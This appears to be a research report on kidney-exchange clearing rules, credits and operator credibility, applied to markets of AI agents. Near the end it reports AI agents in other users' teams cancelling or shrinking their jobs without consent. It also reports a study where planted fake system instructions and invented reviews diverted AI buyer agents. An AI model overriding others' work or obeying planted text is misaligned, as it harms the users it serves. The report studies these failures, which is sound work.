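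Comparing the honest plan with the plan that results when H hides pairs shows why H can never gain. The swaps that appear in only one plan form rings and lines in which the two plans alternate. In a ring, both plans serve the same patients. In a line, the honest plan has at least as many in-house swaps for H, because the rule puts those first. If both plans have the same number of in-house swaps, the honest plan also has at least as many swaps between the hospitals, because the clearing house had more pairs to choose from.

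If the honest plan has more in-house swaps, H loses at least two transplants by hiding pairs and can regain at most two through swaps with J. Whenever the line passes through J's pairs, it enters on a swap from one plan and leaves on a swap from the other. Otherwise, one plan would have fewer in-house swaps for J than it could. The entering and leaving swaps cancel out, so only the first and last swaps between the hospitals can be extra.

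The rule always completes at least half the maximum number of swaps. Every swap in the largest possible set shares a pair with a swap the rule chose, since otherwise the rule would have added it. Each chosen swap involves two pairs, so it can block at most two swaps in that set. The rule can complete only half the maximum when four pairs form a line and each can swap only with its neighbors. If J has the middle two and H has the ends, the rule carries out J's in-house swap and serves two patients, although two swaps between the hospitals would have served all four. Chen and de Raaij report that the rule reaches about 90% of the maximum in practice.

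### Mix-and-Match

With three participants, putting in-house swaps first no longer ensures that honest reporting is a participant's best choice. Suppose ten pairs are in a line, each can swap only with a neighbour, and they belong, in order, to H, K, L, H, H, H, H, K, L and H. The rule has to swap pair 4 with 5 and pair 6 with 7. Pairs 1 and 3 then compete for pair 2, and pairs 8 and 10 compete for pair 9. If the clearing house tosses a coin to decide each contest, H can expect five transplants. If H hides pairs 5 and 6 and swaps them in-house, the clearing house can swap 1 with 2, 3 with 4, 7 with 8 and 9 with 10, which gives H six transplants in total.

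H can gain because the line now runs from K to L before it returns to H, so the swaps no longer cancel out. The Mix-and-Match rule, which Ashlagi and colleagues published in 2015, prevents this by banning some swaps:

1. Put each participant in one of two groups by tossing a coin.
2. Ban swaps between different participants in the same group.
3. Among the remaining packings, find those with the most in-house swaps for every participant.
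4. Choose the largest of these.

Every permitted swap between participants now crosses from one group to the other, so the argument for two participants applies again. It holds for any split, so it still applies if participants know the groups before they report.

A fixed split of the participants could rule out every useful swap. Splitting them by coin toss instead gives each swap between participants an even chance of being allowed. Putting in-house swaps first can also lose half of the swaps. The two losses never affect the same swap, so the guarantee is half rather than a quarter.

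Suppose the best packing has 100 swaps and 60 of them share a pair with an in-house swap. Each in-house swap can block at most two others, so there are at least 30 in-house swaps. The other 40 swaps don't conflict with any in-house swap, and the coin tosses ban 20 of them on average, leaving 20. The rule therefore completes at least 50 swaps on average.

Mix-and-Match covers only two-way swaps, and it does not stop participants from agreeing to hide items. If K and L can swap only with each other, the rule bans their swap half the time, so they do better to hide both items and trade privately.

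For two participants, a lottery can guarantee more. Caragiannis, Filos-Ratsikas and Procaccia (2015), in *An Improved 2-Agent Kidney Exchange Mechanism*, designed one that completes at least two thirds of the possible swaps on average. Its protection is weaker than Mix-and-Match's because hiding pairs, though it can't improve a participant's average result, might help a participant that knew how the lottery would turn out. They also proved that a rule can't guarantee more than half if it never leaves an available swap undone and stays strategyproof for every outcome of its lottery. An exchange for AI agents would therefore have to draw the lottery after collecting the reports, using numbers that the agents can't predict.

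### Longer cycles and false limits

Italy, Portugal and Spain can lose transplants because each country settles its internal plan before the joint clearing. In the line of seven pairs, H might swap pair 2 with pair 3 instead of pair 3 with pair 4, and the total would drop from six transplants to four.

A joint clearing house can avoid this by comparing all the in-house plans that are equally good for their owners. When Blom and colleagues simulated this version with cycles of up to three pairs, it lost between 4.1% and 15.7% of transplants on average, depending on the patient data and on the number and size of the hospitals. This version isn't strategyproof, but when only one hospital withheld the pairs it could match in-house, that hospital gained at most 1.1% on average.

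Colley and colleagues also start with in-house exchanges, but their rule targets a different lie, in which a country understates how much of an international cycle it can handle:

1. Each country clears its own pool and removes the pairs it has matched.
2. The clearing house lists every international cycle that the other pairs could form, up to an agreed length, and ignores the limits that countries have declared.
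3. It goes through the list in random order and picks each cycle that shares no pair with one it has already picked.
4. It then checks the limits. If a cycle breaks them, it looks for a shorter cycle among the same pairs that respects the limits and enters each country at most once. If there is none, it cancels the cycle.

A false limit can't affect which cycles the clearing house picks in the third step. It can only lead to a cancellation or to a replacement that is no better for the country.

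In the earlier example, the block cycle gives country K four transplants and country L two, and the alternating cycle gives each country three. The new rule picks each cycle half the time, so K expects 3.5 transplants and L expects 2.5. If K falsely claims that a cycle may enter the country only once, the clearing house still picks the alternating cycle half the time but then cancels it, so K's expected number drops to two. The equivalent lie by L would reduce L's to 1.5.

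This works only if the clearing house doesn't try another cycle after a cancellation. If it did, K's lie would always lead to the block cycle. An operator that earned a fee for each trade might find it hard not to try another.

In theory, the rule could lose most of the possible transplants. If international cycles have at most four pairs but one cycle overlaps with 19 others, the rule guarantees only a twentieth of the maximum. Colley and colleagues proved that no rule with the same protections can guarantee much more across all pools.

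It did far better in simulations with three countries of equal size, which used 15 pools of 300 pairs modelled on British patients:

| Rule | Transplants, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| Each country clears its own pool, then the clearing house finds the best plan for the other pairs | 79% |
| The rule of Colley and colleagues | 72% |
| Each country clears its own pool and nothing more | About 39% |

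The new rule therefore found 91% as many transplants as the first rule in the table and 84% more than national clearing alone. Most of its loss came from letting countries match their own pairs first. Protection against false limits added only about seven percentage points to the loss. When one country had half the pairs, another a third and the last a sixth, the rule reached 64% to 74% of the maximum, depending on the limits.

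A country can still lie about the longest cycle it can carry out at home. Colley and colleagues describe a pool in which a country claims a cap of three instead of four, which raises its own transplants from five to six but lowers the total from eight to seven. They expect such lies to be easy to spot because national caps are usually public. A company's limits on in-house trades might not be public. Colley and colleagues left the question of hidden pairs to future work.

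### Plans that nobody wants to reject

Blom and colleagues call a rule rejection-proof if no hospital can gain by rejecting part of the finished plan, provided the others accept it. Their exact rule looks for the largest plan of this kind. It starts with a plan that maximizes transplants and checks whether any hospital could do better by withdrawing some of its pairs and matching them in-house. If so, the program adds a condition to prevent this, solves the problem again, and repeats the check until every hospital would accept the plan.

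In the earlier example with pairs a, b and c, the exact rule keeps the cycle through a and replaces the one through c with the hospital's in-house swap of b and c. This gives five transplants instead of six, which is no better than letting the hospital reject the cycle. In larger pools, the rule can often find another plan that every hospital would accept.

The in-house-first rule is also rejection-proof, because it gives each hospital as many in-house transplants as possible, and a hospital can drop cycles with other hospitals but can't add new ones. A third rule, reject-and-rebuild, lets hospitals reject parts of the best plan until no hospital wants to reject any more, then searches for cycles among the pairs still waiting.

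| Rule | Average loss of transplants in different settings |
|---|---|
| Exact rejection-proof rule | 0–1.0% |
| Reject-and-rebuild | 0–7.8% |
| In-house first | 4.1–15.7% |
| Maximize transplants, then every hospital rejects what it dislikes | 0–8.9% |

The exact rule takes a lot of computation. In a test, each pool had 192 pairs and eight donors who wanted nothing in return. When hospitals valued all transplants equally, the program solved at least 28 of every 30 pools within three hours. It solved only two of 30 when hospitals valued some transplants more than others and two hospitals each had half the pool. AI agents would probably value most goods unequally, so the harder case may be more relevant to them.

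The exact rule is not strategyproof against withholding, but it removes most of the gain from the simplest strategy, in which a hospital withholds every pair it can match in-house. When only one hospital did this, it gained at most 2.0% on average, compared with up to 7.6% under a rule that maximizes transplants. In most settings it lost under the exact rule, by as much as 8.3%. Blom and colleagues did not test more selective withholding, which an AI agent could search for.

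### Spare items that keep groups from leaving

Several participants might reject a plan together even if none would do so alone. A plan is safe from this if it is in the weak core, meaning that no group can leave and make every member better off. Some pools have no such plan.

*Core Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (Csáji and Nguyen, 2026) contains an example that resembles five companies seated around a table. Each can trade with only one of its neighbours, and every trade gives two items to the company on the right and one to the company on the left. Under any plan, at most two trades can go ahead, so at least one company gets nothing. That company can offer a trade to the neighbour on its right, who has at most one item and would now get two. Both gain, so they abandon the plan.

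One spare item would solve the problem. Suppose two trades go ahead and the clearing house gives an item from its own stock to the fifth company. The company then no longer gains by trading with the neighbour on its right. It would still like to trade with the neighbour on its left, but that neighbour already has two items and would lose one.

In kidney exchange, the spare items would come from altruistic donors, who give a kidney without asking for one in return. In the worst case, the number of donors needed grows in proportion to the pool's size. For two-way swaps, it never exceeds the largest number of rings with an odd number of pairs that share no pair and have no possible swaps between them. Odd rings matter because swaps within them always leave a pair out. Csáji and Nguyen proved that in large random pools this number almost always grows no faster than the logarithm of the pool's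 size.

Their simulations, which had up to 500 pairs and between five and 30 organisations, needed far fewer donors. Only one of 300 cases needed an altruistic donor, and one was enough. To save computing time, the researchers checked only groups of up to four organisations.

An exchange for AI agents could keep a reserve of goods, such as unsold machine time, for this purpose, but the reserve would not make reports honest. The line of seven pairs is a counterexample to Csáji and Nguyen's suggestion that core plans also stop hospitals from keeping their easy pairs. The plan that gives H and J three transplants each is in the core, but if the clearing house always picks the largest core plan, H still gains by hiding pairs 2 and 3.

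### Patients who hide a second donor

A participant may also hide an item that it would give up if it had to. In *Kidney Exchange with Dual Donors*, Caragiannis, Gawron and colleagues (2026) studied patients with two willing donors. One donor can take part in a swap that gets the patient a kidney, and the other can give to somebody else. In simulated pools where a fifth of the patients had two donors, using both donors served 9% to 14% more patients than using only one.

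A patient with two willing donors who can get a kidney by offering only one has no medical reason to mention the other, and hiding that donor spares a relative an operation. The researchers therefore looked for rules under which hiding a donor reduces the patient's own chance of getting a kidney.

Without a lottery, penalizing patients who hide donors can lose many transplants. Suppose patients 1 and 2 can swap, and their second donors could give to patients 3 and 4. If patient 1 hides a donor, the clearing house can punish this only by cancelling the swap, and then nobody gets a kidney. The study puts the limit for rules without a lottery at half the maximum number of transplants, although this example seems to rule out any guarantee. The study's rule that reaches half uses only one donor per patient. Under that rule, hiding a donor never helps the patient, but it may not hurt them either.

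Caragiannis and colleagues come close to the maximum by using a lottery. Their rule cancels the whole round with a small probability, which rises slightly for every second donor missing from the list. Suppose 100 patients can list two donors each but report only 120 in total, so 80 second donors are missing. If each missing donor adds 0.01 percentage points, the chance of cancellation is 0.8%, and a patient who hides a donor raises it to 0.81%.

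That is enough for the proof, which requires only that the patient's chance falls, but it would hardly persuade a family to accept another operation. Raising the penalty to 0.4 points per missing donor would cancel nearly a third of all rounds. An AI agent selling a shop's stock would probably respond the same way, offering a second item only if the better chance of a trade was worth more to the shop than the item.

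### Do large pools make lying pointless?

In large pools, keeping reports honest can mean losing far fewer trades. Ashlagi and Roth proved in 2014 that in large random kidney pools, a clearing house can nearly always give each hospital as many transplants as it could arrange alone, with little loss in the total. They also designed a rule for such pools under which reporting fully is close to a hospital's best choice if the others do too.

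Ashlagi and Roth's results depend on compatibility being partly random and on each hospital being a small part of the pool, as well as on the pool being large. Without those first two conditions, a hospital can gain a lot by hiding pairs even in a large pool. For example, a thousand separate copies of the line of seven pairs make a pool of 7,000. A rule that maximizes transplants leaves out one pair in each line, so either H or J owns at least 500 of the 1,000 pairs left out. That hospital can gain at least 500 transplants by hiding pairs in every line.

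Real pools may also be too small. In some simulations, Blom and colleagues used the same patient model as Ashlagi and Roth and gave every hospital ten pairs. When only one hospital withheld pairs, it gained 3.8% on average in pools of four hospitals and 3.1% in pools of 16, with no clear trend in between.

Blum and Gölz (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Kidney Exchange in a Slightly Semi-Random Model*, studied a single chain of transplants that starts with an altruistic donor. In the worst case, no rule can keep hospitals even approximately honest and also produce chains close to the longest possible. But they found an approximately honest rule that does better once a relatively small number of random compatibilities are added to the pool. It produces chains as long as any that average several transplants in a row per hospital visit, though it still can't match the longest chain overall.

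*Strategy-proofness in the Large* (Azevedo and Budish, 2019) gives the general argument for large markets. If a rule meets the paper's definition and the market is large enough, honesty is nearly optimal for a participant who knows how likely each report is but not what the others reported. In such a market, one person's report matters less than the chance variation in everyone else's.

Not every rule meets this definition. In the market with a cap of two, A prefers B's item, B prefers C's and C prefers A's. Suppose there are 1,000 participants of each kind, and the clearing house arranges as many swaps between A's and B's as it can before considering others. If everyone reports honestly, all the C's are left out. If one B declares the A's items unacceptable, the clearing house pairs that B with a C, and the lie gets them their first choice, just as it did with only three participants.

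### Agents that can predict the pool

The large-market argument holds if agents can predict typical demand, but not if they can predict the actual reports. Suppose a lie works only if exactly 500 of 1,000 other participants ask for a certain item, and each does so with probability one half. The lie works about 2.5% of the time. With only ten other participants, a lie that needs exactly five requests works about 25% of the time. If a failed lie leaves the agent more than slightly worse off, lying isn't worth the risk in the larger market.

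An agent that learns from past markets that half of the participants usually ask for the item is no better off, because Azevedo and Budish already assume that participants know this. But an agent that can predict the exact number can choose to lie only when the lie will work. That would still be just one market in 40, or about 25 markets a day if the agent traded in 1,000 of them.

Agents that run on the same model weaken the argument further. One agent may be able to predict another's report by working out what it would report itself. The definition also requires reports to be independent, and these may not be. If hundreds of agents make the same false report at once, their combined effect could be large even though each agent's effect is tiny. A provider that coordinates thousands of agents is also a large participant.

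A clearing house can make prediction harder by keeping all reports secret until clearing is finished. Mix-and-Match and uncapped TTC with one item per agent don't depend on secrecy, because both stay strategyproof even when an agent knows every other report.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Manipulation prevented | Manipulation still possible | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house swaps first, two participants | Hiding items | Hiding items, once a third participant joins | At least half of the maximum; about 90% in practice |
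| Mix-and-Match | Hiding items, with any number of participants | Hiding items together and trading them privately | At least half of the maximum on average; two-way swaps only |
| Two-thirds lottery, two participants | Hiding items without knowing the lottery's outcome | Hiding items after predicting the outcome | At least two thirds of the maximum on average |
| In-house first, cycles of up to three | Rejecting parts of the plan | Hiding items, with small average gains in simulations | 4.1–15.7% of trades |
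| Random choice of international cycles | Understating limits on international cycles | Understating the cap on in-house cycles; nobody has studied hidden items | 28% of trades with equal countries |
| Exact rejection-proof rule | Rejecting parts of the plan | Hiding items, usually at a loss in simulations | At most 1% of trades, but heavy computing |
| Spare items from the clearing house | Groups leaving to trade separately | Hiding items | One spare item in one of 300 simulated cases |
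| Small chance of cancelling the round | Hiding a second item that has no other value to its owner | Hiding a second item that the owner would rather keep | Close to zero with a tiny penalty; many lost rounds with a larger one |

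## Do credits earned over repeated rounds make participants report everything?

Credits can make full reporting worthwhile for a participant that will stay in the exchange for a long time, such as a hospital or a large company. They are much less effective for one that can leave early or return under a new name. No published experiment seems to have tested AI agents in an exchange with credits, so applying these results to agents is an inference.

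In the line of seven pairs, the numbers of transplants that hospitals H and J could each secure by hiding pairs add up to seven, but only six transplants are possible. A clearing house that runs every month can promise the hospital that falls short an extra transplant in a later round. It can often keep that promise without reducing the total number of transplants, because several plans may have the same total and differ only in whose patients they serve.

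### Credits for reporting pairs

Hajaj, Dickerson and colleagues (2015), in *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Kidney Exchange Using a Credit Mechanism*, designed a rule of this kind after a colleague suggested something like a frequent-flyer scheme. Each hospital has a credit balance. Let k be the average number of pairs it receives per round. In every round, the clearing house does the following:

1. It compares the number of pairs the hospital reports with k. It adds 4k credits for each pair above k and subtracts 4k for each pair below.
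2. It finds the largest possible number of transplants and keeps only the plans that reach it.
3. It goes through the hospitals in random order. A hospital with a balance of zero or more gets the remaining plan that is best for its own patients. It pays one credit for each transplant by which that plan beats its worst one. A hospital with a negative balance gets its worst plan and earns the same number of credits.

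Suppose H receives three pairs a round on average, so each reported pair is worth 12 credits. Its balance is −30 after some rounds with few pairs, and it now has six pairs. Two rings of six are possible, but they share one of J's pairs, so only one can go ahead. One ring includes five of H's pairs and the other includes only H's sixth. If H reports everything and J chooses first, J picks the ring that gives H one transplant. If H hides its sixth pair, only the other ring is possible and H gets five transplants.

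In each later round, H has three pairs and comes first in the order, and the largest plans give it either one or three transplants.

| Round | Transplants if H always reports everything | Balance afterwards | Transplants if H hides a pair in round 1 | Balance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 | −6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | −4 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 8 | |

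After two rounds, H would still be better off for having hidden the pair. After four, it would be worse off by two transplants.

The multiplier of 4k makes this work in general. Hajaj and colleagues assume that a hospital never has more than 2k pairs in a round, so hiding one more pair can gain it at most 2k − 1 transplants. Hiding the pair also leaves the hospital 4k credits short of what it would have had. Each transplant it later loses as a result reduces that shortfall by two credits, because it earns a credit instead of spending one. By the time the shortfall is gone, the hospital has lost 2k transplants, at least one more than it gained.

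The rule is therefore strategyproof over the long run, and it still completes as many transplants as possible in every round. But a hospital may do worse in some rounds than it would alone. Hajaj and colleagues describe a version that prevents this, and it lost very few transplants in their simulations.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that hospitals care about their average number of transplants over an endless series of rounds and give earlier rounds no extra weight. It also assumes that every pair leaves after one round, matched or not. That might suit a programme with long gaps between rounds, but the National Kidney Registry looks for matches several times a day. Hajaj and colleagues did not see a straightforward way to extend the rule to pairs that stay longer.

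Credits can also take a long time to matter, because a hospital's treatment depends only on whether its balance is negative. If H had started at zero, it would have had 36 credits after reporting everything and 24 after hiding a pair. It would have received the same treatment in the next round with either balance, and the extra 12 credits would help only once its balance had fallen close to zero.

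The clearing house must also know k. If it expects four pairs a round from H when the true average is three, H loses 16 credits in an average round and can earn back only a few by accepting bad plans. H's balance stays negative whatever it reports, so it has little to lose by hiding pairs.

### Fair shares for countries

Klimentova and three co-authors proposed a different credit system for countries that share a pool. Benedek, Biró and colleagues (2021), in *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes*, explain how it works:

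1. The clearing house calculates each country's fair share of the transplants possible in this round.
2. It adds any credits the country has carried over, which gives the country's target.
3. Among the plans with the most transplants, it picks the one closest to the targets.
4. It carries the difference between each country's target and its actual number into the next round.

The Shapley value is one measure of a country's fair share. It is the average number of transplants the country adds by joining the pool, taken over every order in which the countries could join one at a time.

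In an example from Benedek and colleagues, the first round has four pairs in a line, and each can swap only with its neighbours. Country 2 has the middle two pairs, and countries 1 and 3 each have one end pair. In the second round, each country has one pair, and country 1's pair can swap with either of the others.

| | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: fair share | 2/3 | 8/3 | 2/3 |
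| Round 1: transplants | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Credits carried over | −1/3 | +2/3 | −1/3 |
| Round 2: fair share | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Round 2: target | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Round 2: transplants | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Country 2 could have arranged a swap alone in the first round, so it gets the larger share. Its credits then break the tie in the second round, and all three balances return to zero.

Benedek and colleagues simulated six years of quarterly rounds with 4 to 15 countries and two-way swaps. With shares based on the Shapley value, the average deviation from countries' targets was at most 0.52%. When the program picked any of the largest plans without considering targets, the deviation was about 14%, according to a later poster by the same group.

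The results were similar without a cap on cycle length. In *Computing Balanced Solutions for Large International Kidney Exchange Schemes When Cycle Length Is Unbounded* (Benedek, Biró and colleagues, 2023), the average deviation was at most 0.90% for up to ten countries under the best measure of fair shares. Allowing cycles of any length produced 46% more transplants than two-way swaps, though some cycles were very long.

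### Do fair shares discourage hiding?

These simulations tested whether the credit system is fair, but not whether it makes countries report honestly. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) notes that the system assumes countries are not strategic.

Shares based on the Shapley value should nevertheless discourage hiding. In the line of seven pairs, H and J can each arrange two transplants alone and six together, so each one's fair share is three. If H hides pairs 2 and 3, its fair share of the remaining pool is one, but the only plan that maximizes transplants in that pool gives it two. H then has four transplants, including two from its in-house swap, and owes one. If the clearing house collects that debt later, H ends up with three, the same as if it had been honest.

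The same reasoning works for any pool. If a country hides pairs and swaps them in-house, the joint pool could have made the same swaps. Reporting those pairs would therefore have added at least as many transplants to the joint pool, whatever order the countries joined in. So hiding them can't increase the country's total if the clearing house eventually settles every balance.

A credit system may not be able to repay the credits participants earn, because it can do so only when several plans tie for the most transplants. Benedek and colleagues show that balances could in theory grow forever, although this never happened in their simulations.

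The clearing house has to collect debts as well as repay credits. *The Operational Impact of Registry size, Cycle length, and Blood Type Distribution* (2020) compares a system that does both with one that makes up shortfalls but never takes back a surplus. Under the second system, H would keep its fourth transplant.

Shapley values would be difficult to calculate exactly for a large market of AI agents, because the calculation requires the best plan for every possible group of participants. Fifteen countries form 32,768 groups, but 100 agents form more than 10³⁰, so the clearing house would have to estimate the values from a sample of groups.

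### Points for what each item adds

Hajaj and colleagues' rule gives a hospital the same credits for a pair that is easy to match as for one that almost nobody can use. Agarwal and colleagues would instead reward each submission according to its marginal product, the number of extra transplants it makes possible across the pool. They estimated these values for the National Kidney Registry, where a hospital's only reward for most submissions was the chance of a match.

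| Submission | Chance of a match | Extra transplants made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Type O altruistic donor | 0.93 | 1.74 |
| Easy-to-match pair, such as a type A patient with a type O donor | 0.80 | 1.34 |
| Hard-to-match pair, such as a type O patient with a type A donor | 0.36 | 0.05 |

Hospitals would earn points equal to these marginal products and spend one point for each of their patients who got a kidney. Take a hospital with two easy pairs that could swap in-house for two transplants. If it reports both pairs, it can expect 1.6 transplants for those patients. It earns 2.68 points and spends 1.6, which leaves about one point towards a kidney for one of its hard-to-match patients. Reporting is then worth about 2.7 transplants to the hospital, compared with two for hiding the pairs.

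Agarwal and colleagues recommend subsidies as well as points, because they found that the exchange doesn't produce enough transplants to also make up for hospitals' fees and staff costs. The clearing house would also have to limit how many points a hospital could owe. A strict limit gives hospitals more reason to contribute, but it can block worthwhile trades.

Balances may also become impossible to repay if participants have too few partners. Sentenac, Yang and Yu (2026), in *When do token systems stabilize?*, studied a model in which a random hospital contributes an easy pair in each round. The clearing house randomly draws two candidates from that hospital and its partners, and the one that has contributed more gets a transplant for a hard-to-match patient. Balances keep returning to zero if one central hospital has three partners that work only with it, but not if it has four. The four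 outer hospitals contribute 80% of the easy pairs, but at least one of them is a candidate in only 79.2% of rounds, so the exchange owes them more and more.

### What real programmes do

The National Kidney Registry has adopted a credit system. According to Benedek and colleagues, hospitals gain credits for registering easy-to-match pairs and lose them for registering hard-to-match ones. Agarwal and colleagues, writing when the scheme was still an experiment, did not believe it was based on marginal products. Most US clearing houses also have a simpler reward. When a hospital submits an altruistic donor, the clearing house finds a kidney for one of that hospital's patients who has no donor.

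Britain, Canada and the Netherlands instead require hospitals to take part in a single national programme. The fair-share system for countries still appears to be a proposal. Outside medicine, babysitting cooperatives and food banks have used tokens to track who has contributed.

### Would credits keep AI agents honest?

Credits probably suit companies whose agents manage many users' items. These companies also have the most to gain from withholding. The holiday-home company with 5,000 members would have a lasting identity, many future rounds and a fairly predictable supply of homes. Its agent wouldn't need to remember past rounds, because the clearing house would keep the balance. But the company would have to tell the agent what credits are worth, because an agent told only to arrange as many swaps as possible this week would have no reason to earn them.

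A short-lived agent has less reason to report everything. In the table for hospital H, H loses four transplants in the first round by reporting everything and gains six over the next three. If H valued a transplant 20% less for each round of delay, those six would be worth only 3.9 first-round transplants, so H would do better by hiding the pair. A 20% chance each round that the exchange closes for good would have the same effect.

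Credits are even less effective when participants can easily open new accounts. A participant with a balance of −30 could abandon its account and open a new one at zero. A clearing house could start every newcomer with a negative balance, but that would punish honest newcomers. It could also require a deposit or link each account to a verified person or company. Sentenac and colleagues mention a design that settles balances in money when participants leave, but this wouldn't be possible where payment is banned.

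The company's members might object to credits even if the company gained from them. A member whose popular home earned the credits might never benefit, because the company could spend them on another member's swap. A personal agent that took part for only one holiday would have little use for credits.

### How agents could game the credits

An agent could easily exploit a rule that counts every report equally by submitting worthless items. With an average of three items a round, each extra item would earn the agent 12 credits. A hospital would need a real patient and a willing donor to add a report, but software could list unreadable books or unusable machine time with almost no effort.

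Agarwal and colleagues would prevent this by awarding points only after a transplant. To make up for submissions that never lead to one, they would divide the marginal product by the chance of a match. An easy pair would earn 1.34 / 0.80, or about 1.7 points, once its patient received a kidney. An agent could still submit the worst item that qualified for a valuable category and that somebody would accept.

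Shares based on the Shapley value give no credit for useless items, but agents could exploit them by splitting their holdings. Suppose a ring of three trades needs one item from Xan and two from Yara. Neither can trade alone, so each has a fair share of one and a half trades. Yara receives two items and owes half a credit. If she puts her items in separate accounts, there appear to be three equally essential participants, each with a share of one trade, and she owes nothing.

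Other tricks depend on timing. An agent could hide items while the clearing house was estimating its average supply, then earn credits for reporting a normal amount. If the clearing house updated point values only once a month, an agent could hold back items whose value was about to rise and quickly submit those whose value was about to fall. An agent could also run up the largest debt allowed and then leave without repaying it.

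## What changes when an AI model runs the clearing?

The results so far assume that the clearing house follows its published rule. An AI model running the clearing might break the rule by mistake, because a participant persuaded it to do them a favour, or because its owner wanted one. Participants often could not tell. Letting a fixed solver choose the cycles is therefore safer, even if a model helps collect the reports. The evidence comes from auctions, school choice, and simulated workplaces and shops, so applying it to exchange cycles is again an inference.

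### Cheating that no participant can detect

In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) studied an auctioneer who communicates with each bidder privately. If the highest bid in a second-price auction is $100 and the next is $60, the auctioneer can charge the winner $99 by claiming that someone else bid that much. The winner can't object, because a real bid of $99 would have led to the same price.

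A departure from the rule is safe for the operator if each participant's experience has an innocent explanation, meaning that some set of reports by the others would have produced it under the rule. A mechanism is credible if no safe departure leaves the operator better off than following the rule. The second-price auction is not credible. Akbarpour and Li cite an auctioneer in Connecticut who admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot.

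"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" proves that no auction can be sealed-bid, strategyproof and credible at once if it maximizes revenue and charges only the winner. A first-price auction is credible but not strategyproof. An auction with a rising price is both credible and strategyproof, but it needs many rounds. The auctioneer has little reason to invent bids in it, since a real bidder might quit at the higher price. The rising price that helped AI agents bid honestly therefore also discourages the auctioneer from cheating.

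An exchange has no revenue to maximize, but its operator may want to favour somebody. Suppose Nora has a lamp, Omar has a radio and Pia has a clock, and the operator has promised to use top trading cycles (TTC) without a cap. Nora likes the radio best, then the clock, then her lamp. Omar and Pia both like the lamp best, then their own item.

| | Nora | Omar | Pia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator follows TTC | Radio (first choice) | Lamp (first choice) | Clock (her own) |
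| Operator favours Pia | Clock (second choice) | Radio (his own) | Lamp (first choice) |
| Innocent explanation for the favour | Omar preferred to keep his radio | Nora wanted the clock most | Nora wanted the clock most |

Each explanation is false, but if it were true, TTC would have produced this result. Nora and Omar can't detect the favour even if they know the rule and see who received what. Both plans involve one swap, so counting trades wouldn't reveal it either. They would have to compare their rankings to detect it.

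Sirguiado and Xie (2026), in *Credibility in School Choice*, found the same weakness in the version of TTC that assigns school places. It isn't credible even when every student sees the whole assignment. Deferred acceptance is credible in that case if the schools' priorities are public and have no ties. A student who sees someone with lower priority at a school they wanted knows that the operator broke the rule. When students see only their own places, which is closer to normal practice, TTC is more credible than deferred acceptance, though still not fully credible.

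More disclosure would not fully solve the problem for efficient trading rules. Möller (2026), in *Transparent matching mechanisms*, showed that an efficient, strategyproof rule prevents all undetectable departures from the rule, deliberate or accidental, only if participants pick in turn, in an order that depends at most on what earlier participants took. Grigoryan and Möller (2024), in *Auditability in School Choice*, found that pooling information from two applicants is enough to expose any departure when applicants choose in a fixed order, but top trading cycles (TTC) can require far more applicants.

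Sirguiado and Xie describe one such departure in Washington, D.C., where officials let seven politically connected families bypass the school lottery in 2015. Another occurred in Gothenburg, Sweden, in 2020, when a new computer system miscalculated how close children lived to schools, causing nearly 450 wrong assignments.

### A model that decides in conversation

The most flexible design would let participants describe their wishes to an AI model, which would then choose the trades. But anything they wrote could influence the result, including flattery, false claims and hidden instructions.

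*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested such influences in a simulated market where AI agents ordered meals or hired contractors for customers. In some tests, one business added manipulative claims to its description, such as fake awards, invented reviews or warnings about its rivals. In others, it planted text disguised as a system instruction, such as an order to avoid competitors because of a disease outbreak.

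Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every manipulation attempt. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted too, although the strongest planted instructions had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. When buyers ran on GPT-4o or either of two small open models, planted instructions often diverted all payments. Fake awards and reviews worked especially well on the small models.

Agents on every model favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60% to 100% of the time, and almost never accepted the third. Even in its most balanced result, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. A model that settled trades as messages arrived might therefore favor whichever agent wrote first. A clearing house that collects every report before it starts matching trades would avoid this.

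More options also made outcomes worse for customers. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, their total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An exchange can present far more options than that, since 100 participants have 4,950 possible two-way swaps alone.

These agents were buyers, not clearing houses, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may well be harder to fool. But even a model that resisted every known trick would not be provably strategyproof. A proof has to cover every possible report, and nobody can list everything a participant might write to a model or work out how the model would respond to each message.

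### One agent for everyone, or one for each user

A single model that serves everyone has an advantage over separate agents that must coordinate. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared the two in 77 scenarios with up to five models. In one group of scenarios, four to 16 researchers had to share a computing budget too small for all their jobs.

| Arrangement | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
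|---|---|---|
| One coordinator for all users | 64% of the best possible value | 32% |
| One agent per user, with messages | 30% | 12% |
| One agent per user, without messages | 7% | 2% |

Many agents in large teams did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

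When users shared a food order or a booking and one of them made a special request, the coordinator also honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. In the teams, someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often placed the order before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 46% of the time, and 73% of the time if the software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages.

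Clear procedures could also make separate agents better than a coordinator. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, teams of Opus 5 agents booked urgent patients and rebooked the people they displaced in 71% of cases, compared with 84% for the coordinator. With stricter instructions, the teams reached 95%. The coordinator didn't get the stricter instructions, so this doesn't show that separate agents are better in general.

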